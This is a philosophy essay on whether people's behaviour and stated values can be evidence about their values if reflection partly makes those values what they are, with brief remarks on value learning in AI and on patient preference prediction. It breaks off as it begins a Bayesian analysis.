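# What human behaviour and stated values can tell us about human values, if reflection partly makes values what they are

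## The argument that data about people cannot show what they value

Economists, pollsters, doctors and software engineers often need to know what particular people value, and they mostly work from records such as purchases, survey replies, medical histories and clicks. Many philosophers think a person's values depend partly on what she endorses, or would endorse, when she thinks about how to live, and not only on the wants that happen to move her. A purchase or a click seems to leave out that thinking. If it does, these records may seem to show nothing about her values.

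Suppose Ana, whose father lives alone in another city, tells friends and pollsters that family comes first. On ten evenings, she has a free hour after dinner. She calls her father on two of them and watches videos on the other eight until it is too late to call. An observer with her phone log and survey reply could still be unsure what she values. Perhaps family does come first, but she struggles to resist the videos. Perhaps she values an hour of rest more than she likes to admit, and says "family comes first" because that is what people in her family say. Or perhaps she has never compared what she says with how she spends her evenings, and there is no settled answer until she does.

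### What the words mean

*Observational data* are records of what people do, say and write when nobody has intervened to change how they think. Ana's phone log and her survey reply both count. A *revealed preference* is a ranking of options that an observer infers from choices between them. An observer would infer from Ana's log that she prefers videos to calls, since she chose videos on eight evenings and calls on two. A *stated value* is what a person says matters to her, in a survey, in conversation or in writing. *Reflection* is thinking again about what to want or do, with more information, more argument or more attention to one's own inconsistencies. The last two are easy to confuse. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, describe stated preferences as proxies for what users would choose after careful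 consideration. They are only proxies, because Ana can say that family comes first without having reflected on it.

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) argues that a person's values are the principles and ends she would say define a good and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. He admits that few people have worked out such a conception, but thinks everyone has some long-term aims and norms they are willing to defend.

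Wanting something is different from valuing it. Watson's examples are a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in the act. More often, a person sees some value in two things and has a stronger desire for the one she values less, which may be Ana's position at nine in the evening. Watson still thinks valuing is connected to wanting. If a person were never inclined to act on a supposed value, even in fitting circumstances, that would count against its being her value.

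Valuing a thing also differs from believing it good. Ana may believe that string quartets are good and never think about them. *Scheffler, Tradition and Value* (Kumar, 2018) describes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing. On this account, someone who values a thing for its own sake believes it is worth valuing, is open to a range of emotions about it, regards those emotions as merited, and tends to treat facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do. If Ana values her relationship with her father in this sense, she will tend to treat his loneliness as a reason to call him, and if she feels guilty after the eighth evening of videos, she will think the guilt is deserved.

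What is good for Ana is also distinct from what she values. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, defends a theory that bases a person's welfare on what she values, but even he has to answer the objection that people sacrifice themselves or hold values that conflict with their physical and emotional needs. Ana might value nursing her father even though it harms her health. A doctor who measured her sleep and blood pressure would learn something about her welfare but could still be wrong about her values.

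### The premises, and why people accept them

The argument runs:

1. A person's reflection partly fixes what she values.
2. Records of what she does and says do not record that reflection.
3. Data that do not record what fixes a fact tell us nothing about that fact.

So the records tell us nothing about what she values.

"Partly fixes" in premise 1 means that reflection, actual or hypothetical, is part of what makes it true that Ana values something. It is not only her way of finding out. (Theories differ over how reflection does this; the premise needs only that it does.)

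Cases of error make the premise attractive. Joe Carlsmith describes several in *On the limits of idealized values*, while explaining the appeal of a view he goes on to criticise. One woman feels passionately about a cause, but would drop it if she realised she only wanted to impress a friend. Another prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and pays for each exchange of holiday tickets until she notices she is going in a circle. A third wants her colleague to suffer and wishes she did not. In each case, wanting something doesn't settle what the person values, and thinking again looks like the natural way to settle it.

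Carlsmith also imagines a robot whose goal is written in a particular slot in its program. The robot's behaviour reveals the goal but plays no part in making it the goal, and an engineer could read the slot instead. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot. They have conflicting beliefs, habits and feelings, and on the view he describes, some process of reflection is needed to turn these into values. He acknowledges that others may dispute the assumption that humans have no slot, and someone who wanted to resist premise 1 could reasonably begin by disputing it.

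Charles Taylor similarly argues in *Responsibility for Self* that putting what matters to us into words partly shapes it. He describes a man fighting obesity who sees the struggle as a matter of dignity until someone persuades him to see it as a matter of getting more satisfaction overall. The man still wants to stop eating cream cake, but Taylor argues that his desire for self-control has become a different desire. Taylor also thinks that people can be deluded in how they describe what matters to them. If he is right, Ana would change something about her own motives by coming to think of the calls as a debt, or as a pleasure she keeps missing, but she could also be wrong to think of them that way.

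Other evidence for the premise is weaker than it looks. The essay *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* cites everyday remarks, such as a person saying that a goal she chased for years now seems more like a social script than a value of her own. Such remarks suggest that people do not fully know their values, but they fit the view that reflection uncovers existing values just as well as the view that it helps make them. *Aligned with who* also concludes from a survey of 1,000 Americans that respondents may be open to AI systems that follow "reflection procedures", meaning processes for arriving at better values. But people can trust reflection without believing that it makes their values what they are.

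The support for premise 2 is that a recorded act shows little about its source. Watson argues that nothing in the object of a want marks the want as coming from a person's values. What matters is why she wants it, so he expects wants that come from values to be hard to distinguish from other wants in behavioural terms. Ana's two calls might come from the value she places on her father, or from a compunction that her upbringing left in her and that she sees no justification for. On Watson's account, such a compunction is no more a case of valuing than hunger is, but the log would have the same two entries either way.

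What people do online can differ from what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will move it out of reach. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) claims that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. Kim and colleagues provide some direct evidence of the gap among Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media. Of the 38 recruits who passed the other checks, only 4 showed no gap between the content they said they wanted and the content they engaged with. The 38 were paid participants from a single recruitment site, so the proportion may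 not hold for people in general.

Statements are also imperfect evidence of what people value, though they may seem closer to reflection than clicks are. Watson notes that a strong desire can influence what a person is inclined to call good for as long as it lasts, and a sentence like Ana's takes no effort to repeat. Edelman sketches an interview that would establish whether a given choice expressed one of the chooser's values. Ordinary records of choices include no such interview, and Edelman says he is not offering it as a way to collect data on the scale that welfare calculations or recommender systems need.

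Not everyone fully accepts premise 2. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), which draws on Scheffler among others, holds that when a choice rests on deliberation about values, an observer can see those values in the choice. The premise is therefore more plausible for Ana's video log than for, say, a will she redrafted over several weeks.

Premise 3 usually goes unstated. Its appeal is easiest to see when someone has yet to make a decision. Suppose a committee will vote on Thursday. A clerk who searches its files on Tuesday will not find the decision, however carefully he looks, because it does not exist yet. If Ana's values depend on her reflection in the way the decision depends on the vote, her phone log cannot show them before she has reflected.

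A similar thought appears in medical ethics, in a dispute over software that predicts what an unconscious patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports the objection that such predictions, even when they draw on a patient's own digital traces, "differ categorically" from preferences that the patient has formed, reflected on and authorised for later use. But that objection concerns authority, since even a prediction that was right every time would not be an act of the patient's will. Premise 3 concerns evidence, so anyone who holds it needs a further reason to think that the prediction could be right only by luck.

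### What would follow in practice

If the conclusion is correct, what people buy would not show what they value. Economists could still use sales figures to forecast sales, but not to support the claim that a policy gives people more of what matters to them. A pollster who found that most people say they put family first would have learned only that they agree with that statement.

Doctors would be in a worse position, because they often cannot put the decision off. When a patient can no longer decide for herself, the usual standard is *substituted judgment*, which depends on the question of what she would have decided in the present circumstances if she had been able to. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls this the counterfactual question. According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the answer matters because in many cases no treatment is medically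 best, and the choice depends on how the patient herself would weigh the risks and benefits. Relatives who have to guess often guess wrong, which is partly why Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, argue for a predictor fitted to the individual patient. If the argument is sound, neither the relatives nor the software can tell what she would have decided wherever that depends on what she values. Using the patient's *best interests*, the other common standard, might not avoid the problem, since *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes the patient's preferences as central to both standards.

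Designers of systems that learn from human choices assume the opposite, that choices carry information about values. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) restates three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a machine should aim to realise human values, should start out uncertain what they are, and should learn about them by observing people's choices. If choices carried no information about values, observing them would not reduce the machine's uncertainty. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against the wider assumption that preferences adequately represent human values, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that philosophers increasingly share this worry.

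Kleinberg and colleagues show how behaviour can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness. In their model, each user has an impulsive self, which continues to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. When the last one did not, a forward-looking self decides whether to stay. They count the forward-looking self's preferences as the user's real ones. If that self made every decision, longer sessions would mean happier users. Because it doesn't, a session can grow longer either because the content is better or because impulse is making more of the decisions, and a platform that looks only at session length cannot tell which has happened.

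### Uninformative, insufficient, or in need of interpretation

If a platform misreads long sessions, that does not show that its data were uninformative. People who complain about behavioural records easily confuse three conclusions, and the numbered argument is an argument for only one of them.

The claim is that the data are *uninformative*, meaning that they should not change a reasonable observer's probabilities about what a person values. This is very strong, because it implies that an observer who has read Ana's log should be just as confident that she values her father as if the log showed that she had called him on all ten evenings, or on none.

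Calling the data *insufficient* is a much weaker claim. Insufficient data can greatly change how probable each answer is and still leave more than one possible. A witness who saw only that the thief was very tall has not identified him, but her evidence helps the police narrow their search.

Data are *in need of interpretation* when what they support depends on an assumption that isn't in the data. Suppose two readers agree about every entry in Ana's log. One treats every evening as a considered decision and concludes that she values videos more than her father. The other treats the eight evenings as lapses and the two calls as Ana acting on her own judgment, and concludes the reverse. A thermometer with no numbers on it has the same defect, but it measures temperature exactly once someone has marked the freezing and boiling points of water.

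The three conclusions call for different remedies. If Ana's log is merely insufficient, an observer can collect more data, such as a year of evenings or a record of what she did the week her father fell ill. If the log needs interpretation, the two readers may disagree as much after another thousand similar evenings as they did after ten, and one of them will have to defend an assumption about which of Ana's acts express her values. If the log is uninformative, neither more evenings nor a better assumption will help, and anyone who wants to know what Ana values will have to examine her reflection itself.

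## Three ways reflection can bear on values

Suppose that on the Sunday after her ten evenings Ana thinks hard about how she spent them, and concludes that her father matters more to her than the videos do. Perhaps that was true all week and she has only now noticed. Perhaps it is true because she would conclude it whenever she thought about the question calmly and knowing the facts, in which case it would have been true even if she hadn't thought about it on Sunday. Or perhaps the question had no settled answer until she made up her mind on Sunday.

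On the *discovery view*, reflection only finds values that are already there. On the *idealizing view*, what a person would conclude if she reflected under good conditions determines what she values, whether or not she ever reflects. On the *making view*, her actual reflection partly determines what she values.

Premise 1, that a person's reflection partly fixes what she values, is false on the discovery view and true on the idealizing and making views. But those two views don't support the rest of the argument equally well. The clerk found no decision in the committee's files because the committee had not yet voted. That comparison fits the making view but not the idealizing view, on which what Ana would conclude if she thought clearly is already a settled fact.

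### Values that are already there

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) summarises a version of the discovery view that Donald Hubin defends. Hubin gives authority only to a person's actual intrinsic desires, the things she now wants for their own sake. If she gets something she thought she wanted and is disappointed, her disappointment is a sign that she never wanted it intrinsically, but it does not make that true. In Sobel's example of a mistaken want, a woman is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart because she does not know that they are incompatible. Hubin could say that she wanted a happy marriage all along and was wrong about how to get one.

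The difficulty is saying which existing desires are values. Watson's squash player has an actual, intrinsic desire to hit his opponent, yet he sees no value in doing it. So a defender of the discovery view needs another criterion for valuing. She could use Scheffler's combination of belief, emotion and habits of deliberation, all of which Ana could have had on the Friday, before she had thought about her evenings at all.

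She could also accept that humans have no slot in which someone has written their goals, and reply that they have no slot for shyness either. A shy person was shy before noticing it, because shyness is a pattern in how a person feels and behaves. If values are patterns of this kind, the argument fails at its first step.

The discovery view is less convincing when the pattern is mixed. Ana's feelings and habits might support "family first" and "rest first" about equally well, in which case she has nothing definite to discover by reflecting. Someone who thinks there is still an answer for her to reach has a reason to consider what she would conclude, as well as what she is like now.

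### What a person would value under better conditions

Roderick Firth gave an influential early version of this idea in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). He proposed, roughly, that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines them all vividly, has no personal interests or passions at stake, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Such an observer would care no more about Ana's father than about anyone else's. That may be acceptable in an account of right and wrong, which is what Firth wanted, but it cannot distinguish Ana's values from her neighbour's. Later philosophers kept the good conditions but replaced the impartial observer with the person herself.

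Richard Brandt did this for desires. He counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", and Loeb (1995) quotes his rough description of this as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind and sees which desires remain. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new position after this treatment. Ana could ask the same about her evenings. She would picture how the hour of videos and her father's hour usually go, often enough for the pictures to affect what she wants.

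Peter Railton's *Facts and values* (2003) is about non-moral goodness, including what a person's good consists in. A review of his essays, Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, quotes the thought experiment behind his account. It imagines an actual person, A, and a version of her, A+, who has full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. A+ is then asked what she would want A to want, which may differ from what she wants for herself. An Ana+ with perfect self-control could happily keep the video app on her own phone, since she would stop after one clip. But she knows that Ana would not stop, so she might want Ana to delete it.

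Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes the resulting facts as natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Ana could therefore be sincerely wrong about what Ana+ would want for her. But Railton's account is about what is good for Ana, which need not be what she values. To turn it into an account of her values, we would have to let Ana+ consider everything Ana cares about, not only Ana's own good.

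In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) argues that a thing of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then has to say what valuing is, which things are in the right category, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and what kind of necessity the "if and only if" has. For Lewis, to value a thing is to want to want it. His ideal conditions require a full imaginative grasp of the thing, which, as Sobel points out, is less than knowing every truth. If "we" means Ana alone, the theory is an account of what is a value for Ana.

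Premise 1 blurs a distinction in Lewis's theory. On his account, whether Ana *values* calling her father depends on what she wants to want now, while whether calling him is *a value* for her depends on what she would want to want under ideal conditions. Someone who uses Lewis to defend premise 1 must therefore use "what Ana values" to mean the things that are values for her, not her attitude this evening. That use is legitimate, and it leaves room for Ana to be mistaken, as Lewis intends. But a reader who takes the phrase to describe her present attitude can accept everything Lewis says about ideal conditions and still reject premise 1.

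In his contribution to the same symposium (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989, *Dispositional Theories of Value*), Michael Smith asks how a belief that an act is right could guarantee a desire. When someone judges that an act is right, she seems to express a belief, but her judgement also seems to have some necessary connection with being motivated to act. Motivation requires a desire, and beliefs and desires are different things. Smith answers by analysing rightness in terms of what people would be disposed to desire under suitable conditions, so that a belief about what is right is a belief about desires.

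He argues that a person who judges an act desirable will have some motivation to do it unless she is irrational, and he counts the effects of despair, exhaustion and apathy as irrational. So if Ana is too tired at nine o'clock to want to call at all, she may still think the call is worthwhile.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith said that a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of her would want her to do in her actual circumstances. He also expected all fully rational people to agree about what that is. If they did, reflection would remove most of what is distinctive about Ana's values, leaving what comes from her circumstances, which include her tastes. Few of the other idealizers expect so much agreement.

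Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* defines the general form of these views, *idealizing subjectivism*, as the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, she would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. The attitudes might be desires, judgements, commitments or plans. The procedure might add information, make her imagination more vivid, remove biases or make her attitudes consistent.

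The words "and because" distinguish this view from an otherwise similar one. Suppose two philosophers agree that Ana would put her father first if she knew all the facts. The first thinks that family matters whatever anyone feels about it, and that this is one of the facts Ana would learn. The second thinks that family matters, for Ana, because she would feel this way. Both can accept the "if and only if", but only the second accepts the "because", and only the second view gives any support to premise 1. On the first view, good conditions help Ana recognise what matters, but reflection plays no part in making it matter.

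Widespread agreement among idealized people would not show which of them is right. Carlsmith allows that every idealized agent might value the same things, and still counts the view as subjectivist as long as the agents' attitudes explain why those things are valuable, and not the other way round.

### Mistakes that idealization is supposed to correct

The idealizing view gets much of its appeal from cases where a person's present wants seem wrong by her own standards. Carlsmith's cases differ in how much help the person needs.

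Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is really a simple, non-conscious robot built by aliens. Learning this fact would be enough to stop Alfred caring about Doggo in the same way. As Carlsmith observes, this is close to an ordinary mistake about means, because Alfred wrongly thinks that a trip to the park will make a conscious animal happy. A defender of the discovery view can explain the case just as easily, since Alfred cared about conscious animals all along.

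A boulder has trapped Ernesto's hand, and he will die unless he cuts the hand off. He really does not want to, but he would want himself to do it if he could consider the matter dispassionately. Nothing in the case suggests that he has misunderstood his situation, so he lacks calm or willpower rather than information. The natural explanation of why his calm attitude counts is that he values his life more than his hand, but this assumes he already has the value that the calm attitude is supposed to establish. Without that assumption, we need another explanation of why his attitudes when calm have more authority than his attitudes when agitated.

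In the case of vicious desire, Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she did not want it. She may be calm and perfectly well informed. An idealizer who removes the sadistic desire sides with her wish not to have it, and Carlsmith asks why that wish should have authority over the sadistic desire when both are only desires. According to Sobel, Smith similarly objects that views that base reasons on desires have no rationale for appealing to second-order desires over whichever desire is stronger.

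Harriet's wish is not a better guide to what she values merely because it is a judgement on her sadism, while her sadism is not a judgement on anything. Suppose a soldier's officers have taught him to despise pity, and he wishes he did not feel it for a prisoner. His wish is about his pity just as Harriet's is about her sadism, yet many people would say that the pity is the better guide to what he values. If the wish is the better guide in Harriet's case but not in the soldier's, something other than the order of the desires must explain why.

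Ana could resemble any of these people. She might wrongly believe that her father is busy in the evenings and finds calls a nuisance. She might know that he is lonely and be too tired to act on it. Or she might wish videos appealed to her less. On the idealizing view, the answer is clear in the first case, but in the others it depends on which improvements her idealized self receives besides information.

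### Why should ideal conditions matter?

David Enoch turned this into a general objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If you use your watch to tell the time, it makes sense to check that the battery is charged, because the time does not depend on the watch, and a charged watch is more likely to be right. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, the watch could not be wrong, and you would not have that reason to check the battery.

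Idealizers ask what a person would value if she had more information, calm and vivid imagination. These conditions make sense if they help her track a truth about value, but idealizers deny that there is any such truth apart from her attitudes. Enoch thinks the spirit of their view should lead them to give authority to her actual attitudes. He thinks they idealize because actual attitudes give implausible results, which he considers ad hoc.

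An idealizer might appeal to ordinary practice. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to learn more about it and imagine it better. Enoch replies that they do so because they at least tacitly believe in independent facts about value, so their practice supports the view that reflection tracks value rather than constituting it. But he accepts that his argument does not refute an idealizer who says ordinary practice rests partly on a mistake and offers a replacement. As Sobel remarks, this concession weakens his conclusion considerably, because Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their accounts in that spirit.

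Sobel's main reply is that there is an independent truth to track about what the options would be like, though not about their value. Someone whose desire for a thing is based on a false picture of it does not, in one sense, want the thing as it really is. Information corrects her picture, but whether she wants the thing is still up to her. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The tester cleanses her palate between flavours and varies their order, so that toothpaste or the previous spoonful does not distort the taste. These precautions make sense even if nobody knows the right answer in advance or thinks that one flavour is objectively best.

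He also rejects the claim that actual desires are the natural starting point. Enoch thinks that a person's good must not be alien to her. But people are often alienated from their actual desires, and seldom from the desires they would have if they knew more. For example, a visitor who asks locals where to eat does not worry that their advice will give her desires that are not really hers.

This is a good answer for cases like Alfred's. It explains why information should matter to someone who thinks that wanting is the source of value, without appealing to any value that the information helps her find. It gives weaker support to premise 1, because the ice cream test also fits the discovery view. The taster may all along have wanted whichever flavour she would enjoy most, and learned from the test which one that was. Sobel replies that Enoch could not accept this suggestion, since Enoch thinks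 that Hubin's preference for intrinsic desires also needs a justification. That is a fair point against Enoch, but it gives no reason to reject the discovery view.

Sobel's rationale also covers only improvements in what a person knows and can imagine. It doesn't explain why Ernesto should be calm, or why Harriet should be free of a desire whose object she fully understands. Dale Dorsey has argued that both critics and defenders of idealization overlook how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be. These cases support him, because a justification for adding facts doesn't also justify adding willpower.

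Even information can change a desire without correcting it. Someone who vividly imagines the inside of her own stomach may lose her appetite, but that doesn't mean she never really wanted her dinner. Some forecasts may also be impossible. Sobel himself has argued that nobody could experience many possible first kisses and still know what each would be like as a first.

The dispute did not end there. In a later article, Enoch, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he again observes that philosophers who tie value to people's responses rarely let all of their actual responses count. On the arguments so far, his objection leaves the idealizing view standing but puts a demand on it. For each improvement, its defenders have to say why attitudes formed that way have a better claim to be Ana's. They can meet the demand for information about her options. For calm, coherence and self-control they will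 probably have to appeal to how Ana herself thinks she should decide, and she may not have a single opinion about that. (The choice between procedures is a large problem of its own.)

The demand also affects how strongly the idealizing view supports the sceptical argument. If only information matters, Ana and her idealized self may not differ much about her evenings, because she has watched hundreds of videos and made hundreds of calls and already has a fair idea of what both are like.

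### Values that a person makes by reflecting

On the idealizing view, Ana does not need to reflect at all. Other philosophers think her actual reflection matters, though they disagree about how much she can do by reflecting.

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes an addict who craves a drug and also wants to stop taking it. He wants the desire to stop, rather than the craving, to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt says that by forming this higher-order desire, the addict makes the desire to stop more truly his own and withdraws himself from the craving. Ana would do the same if, on Sunday, she came to want her wish to call her father to be the one that moves her.

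Watson objected in *Free Agency* that a desire about desires is still only a desire, and that nothing about its position makes it more truly the person's own. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt put more weight on decision. A person who decides without reservation which desire to stand behind does more than add another desire to those she already has, so it is clearer in what sense she creates something. But Frankfurt never thought that endorsement required careful thought, and he allowed that people can form their higher-order wants capriciously. He also thought some of what we care about is beyond our control. In *On the Necessity of Ideals* (1993), he imagines a mother who concludes after conscientious deliberation that she should give up her child, and then finds that she cannot bring herself to do it. Her deliberation did not change what she cares about, and if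 anything, she learned something it had missed when she tried to act on it.

Christine Korsgaard gives actions a larger part. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she writes about *practical identities*, the descriptions under which a person values herself, such as being a teacher or someone's friend. Ana did not choose to be a daughter, but on Korsgaard's account she decides whether to endorse that role and treat it as a source of reasons. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that a person makes herself into a unified agent through the principles she acts on. Without them she would be a collection of competing impulses. If this is right, Ana must both reach a conclusion on Sunday and act on it in the following week to finish the work.

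That is awkward for premise 2, the claim that records of what Ana does leave out the reflection that fixes her values. If acting on a principle is part of how she makes it hers, then a record of her calls is a record of part of that process, though a poor one, because it does not show which principle she acted on.

Richard Moran is more concerned with the point of view from which a person answers questions about herself. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), he argues that she can often work out what she believes or wants by considering the subject matter and making up her mind. To find out whether she wants to spend Friday evening talking to her father, Ana would normally think about him and about Friday, rather than count her previous calls. Moran discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop gambling and knows how often he has broken such resolutions. The gambler could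 predict from this record that he will fail, but if he treated his resolution only as further evidence about himself, he would no longer be resolving to stop.

This explains why it would be strange for Ana to settle what she values by reading her phone log, but it does not show that anyone else should ignore the log. Similarly, the gambler's wife can respect his right to make up his own mind and still have good reason to hide the savings.

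None of this means that people can make anything a value by deciding to. Taylor argues against that idea in *Responsibility for Self*, using Sartre's story of a young man torn between staying with his sick mother and joining the French Resistance. Sartre thought that only a choice could settle the matter. Taylor replies that if choosing also created the claims, the young man could escape his dilemma by declaring that his mother had no claim on him. He is in agony because both claims matter to him before he chooses. On Taylor's view, putting those claims into words may reshape them, but it does not create them from nothing. Similarly, Ana would have nothing to think about on Sunday if her father had no claim on her.

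Agnes Callard asks how a person could come to have a new value. If it follows from values the person already has, it isn't new, and if it doesn't, choosing it seems arbitrary. In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard argues that people avoid this problem by working towards values they only partly understand. Someone who takes a music course in order to learn to love music does not yet see in a symphony what she hopes to see. She acts for the sake of a value that she knows she grasps poorly and expects to grasp better later. Over years, she makes herself into a person who values music, though she doesn't create the value of music itself. If Ana had never been close to her father, she might do the same by calling him for months before the calls meant much to her.

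Callard's aspirant does things that she does not yet fully value doing, which is a problem for treating behaviour as a direct display of values. But her years of lessons and concerts would show an observer a good deal about what she was coming to value.

### What "partly" can mean

Premise 1 is only the claim that reflection *partly* determines what a person values. How much other facts matter depends on the role of reflection, and the question of what that role is arises for both the idealizing view and the making view.

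Reflection might work as a *veto*, which can reject some of a person's existing desires but cannot add new ones. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, which desires either survive or fail, works largely in this way, and so does Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadism. If reflection is only a veto, Ana cannot come to value anything that she does not already want in some way. An observer who knew what she wanted would therefore know everything she might come to value, but not which of her desires she would reject.

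Or reflection might work as a *tie-breaker*, where the person's other attitudes settle most questions and reflection decides the rest. Ruth Chang defends something like this about reasons in *Grounding Practical Normativity* (2013). She thinks that when the reasons in a person's situation don't favour either option, the person can create a further reason by committing herself to one of them. If Ana's need for rest and her concern for her father leave her evenly divided, her Sunday conclusion would settle which comes first. But it could not make her value videos above her father if all her other attitudes firmly favoured him.

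Finally, reflection might be a *source* of values that are not already contained in a person's present desires. Callard's music student gains such a value through actual effort. Sobel gives a hypothetical case, in which he supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire for it now. Being informed would give him a new desire, rather than just filter or rank the ones he has. This is the strongest of the three senses, and the one in which a list of present wants is the least complete guide to a person's values.

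The sceptical argument works only if reflection is a source of values and its results depend little on where it starts. If reflection is only a veto or a tie-breaker, other facts about a person still determine much of what that person values, and records can be evidence about those facts even if they contain no reflection. The examples that make premise 1 attractive require only a veto or a tie-breaker. The woman who drops a cause when she sees that she wanted to impress her friend exercises a veto, and the traveller with circular preferences has to rank three cities she already likes.

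### Which facts about Ana would be evidence

If the discovery view is right, anything that Ana's existing values help to cause is evidence of them. This includes her calls, her guilt after the eighth evening of videos, her disappointment when her father is out, and what she notices when other people talk about their parents. Her conclusion on Sunday is also evidence, but it describes values she already had on Saturday, and she could be wrong about them. If she said that her father came first but then felt only relief whenever he didn't answer, an observer should doubt her.

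If the idealizing view is right, each fact matters as evidence of what Ana would want under better conditions. If she starts calling her father after learning that he sits by the phone until ten, that shows how she responds to information, and it counts for more than what she did on several evenings when she did not know. If self-control is among the ideal conditions, it also matters whether she calls more often when she has slept well. Her Sunday conclusion comes from an imperfect version of the ideal procedure. It is better evidence if she was calm and well informed, and worse if her sister had just shouted at her. Whether she has ever reflected before matters less, because there can be facts about how she would reflect even if she never has.

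If the making view is right, the relevant evidence is what Ana has already endorsed and whether she stands by it. A promise to her father, a decision to delete the video app, or a long letter working out what she owes him would all count. So would the calls themselves, if Korsgaard is right that people make a principle theirs by acting on it. On this view, her Sunday conclusion is part of what makes her father come first, so an observer who knows about it knows one of the facts that her values consist in. Before Sunday, he can know only the values she has formed so far and the wants and attachments she will have to work with.

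## Why facts fixed by reflection can still be predicted

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that data which do not record what fixes a fact are no evidence about it, is mistaken because evidence for a fact need not be a record of it. The premise drew its appeal from the example of the clerk who searches a committee's files two days before the vote. Suppose he finds a letter there in which five of the seven members promise to vote no. The letter isn't the decision, and the members could still change their minds, but it gives him good reason to expect the proposal to fail.

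Criminal juries are a real example, and researchers have measured how predictable their verdicts are. A jury's deliberation and vote make it true that a defendant is convicted, but not that he committed the crime. The trial evidence doesn't contain the verdict, but it helps an observer predict it.

Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, studied felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. Before the jury decided, the judge wrote down the verdict he or she would have given and rated the evidence for conviction from 1 to 7. If we count each hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal, judge and jury agreed in 75% of trials. That figure overstates a little how well the judges' verdicts predicted the juries', because both convicted most defendants and would have agreed about 61% of the time even if their verdicts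 had been unrelated. Comparing conviction rates is more informative. Juries convicted in about 77% of the trials where the judge would have convicted, and in about 32% of those where the judge would have acquitted.

The judges' ratings of the evidence also helped predict the juries' verdicts. Juries convicted in 12 of the 26 trials where the judge thought the evidence weak, 91 of the 149 where the judge thought it middling, and 98 of the 113 where the judge thought it strong. The judges' own verdicts were hypothetical, and the researchers chose two of the courts partly because of concerns about hung juries, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But premise 3 implies that the ratings shouldn't have helped at all.

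They helped because the evidence affects jurors before they deliberate. *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials* (Garvey, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues) found that, among some 3,000 jurors, the stronger the evidence against the defendant, the more likely a juror was to vote guilty on the first ballot. Research reviewed in *A Jury of One* confirms that the first ballot is strongly related to the final verdict. Close cases may be harder to predict. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) describes an older suggestion that when the evidence is evenly balanced, jurors feel free to express values that the law does not ask them to apply. The trial evidence would then be less useful for predicting the verdict. But the jurors presumably had those values before the trial, and someone who knew them well might have predicted the verdict better.

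On Sunday, when Ana thinks about her evenings, she will use the desires, beliefs and habits of reasoning she already has, which also helped to cause what she did on the ten evenings. A strong attachment to her father, for example, would make her more likely both to call him and to conclude on reflection that he comes first. Her behaviour and her conclusion therefore share a cause, and two effects of one cause are usually evidence of each other. Similarly, a falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, even though it doesn't cause or record the storm, because low pressure produces both.

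If one part of Ana's mind entirely determined how she spent her evenings, and her reflection drew entirely on another, the two would share no cause and her phone log would give no evidence of what she would conclude. Courts tell jurors to decide on the evidence, but nobody tells Ana to give her log any weight, so the log may be less closely linked to her conclusion than trial evidence is to a verdict.

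But premise 3 requires the separation to be complete and to hold for everything that people do and say, which is very hard to believe. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith worries that his possible idealized selves might disagree about a great deal, but he thinks it unlikely that many of them would want to eat as many bricks as they can. We can be just as confident that Ana wouldn't want this after ideal reflection. We base that confidence on what we have observed of her and of other people, although we have never observed her ideal reflection. If premise 3 were true, those observations would give us no reason for it.

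### What ten evenings are worth

To say how strong such evidence is, we need Bayes' rule. Let R be the hypothesis that Ana would, on reflection, endorse her video evenings, and let D be the data. In terms of odds, the rule is:

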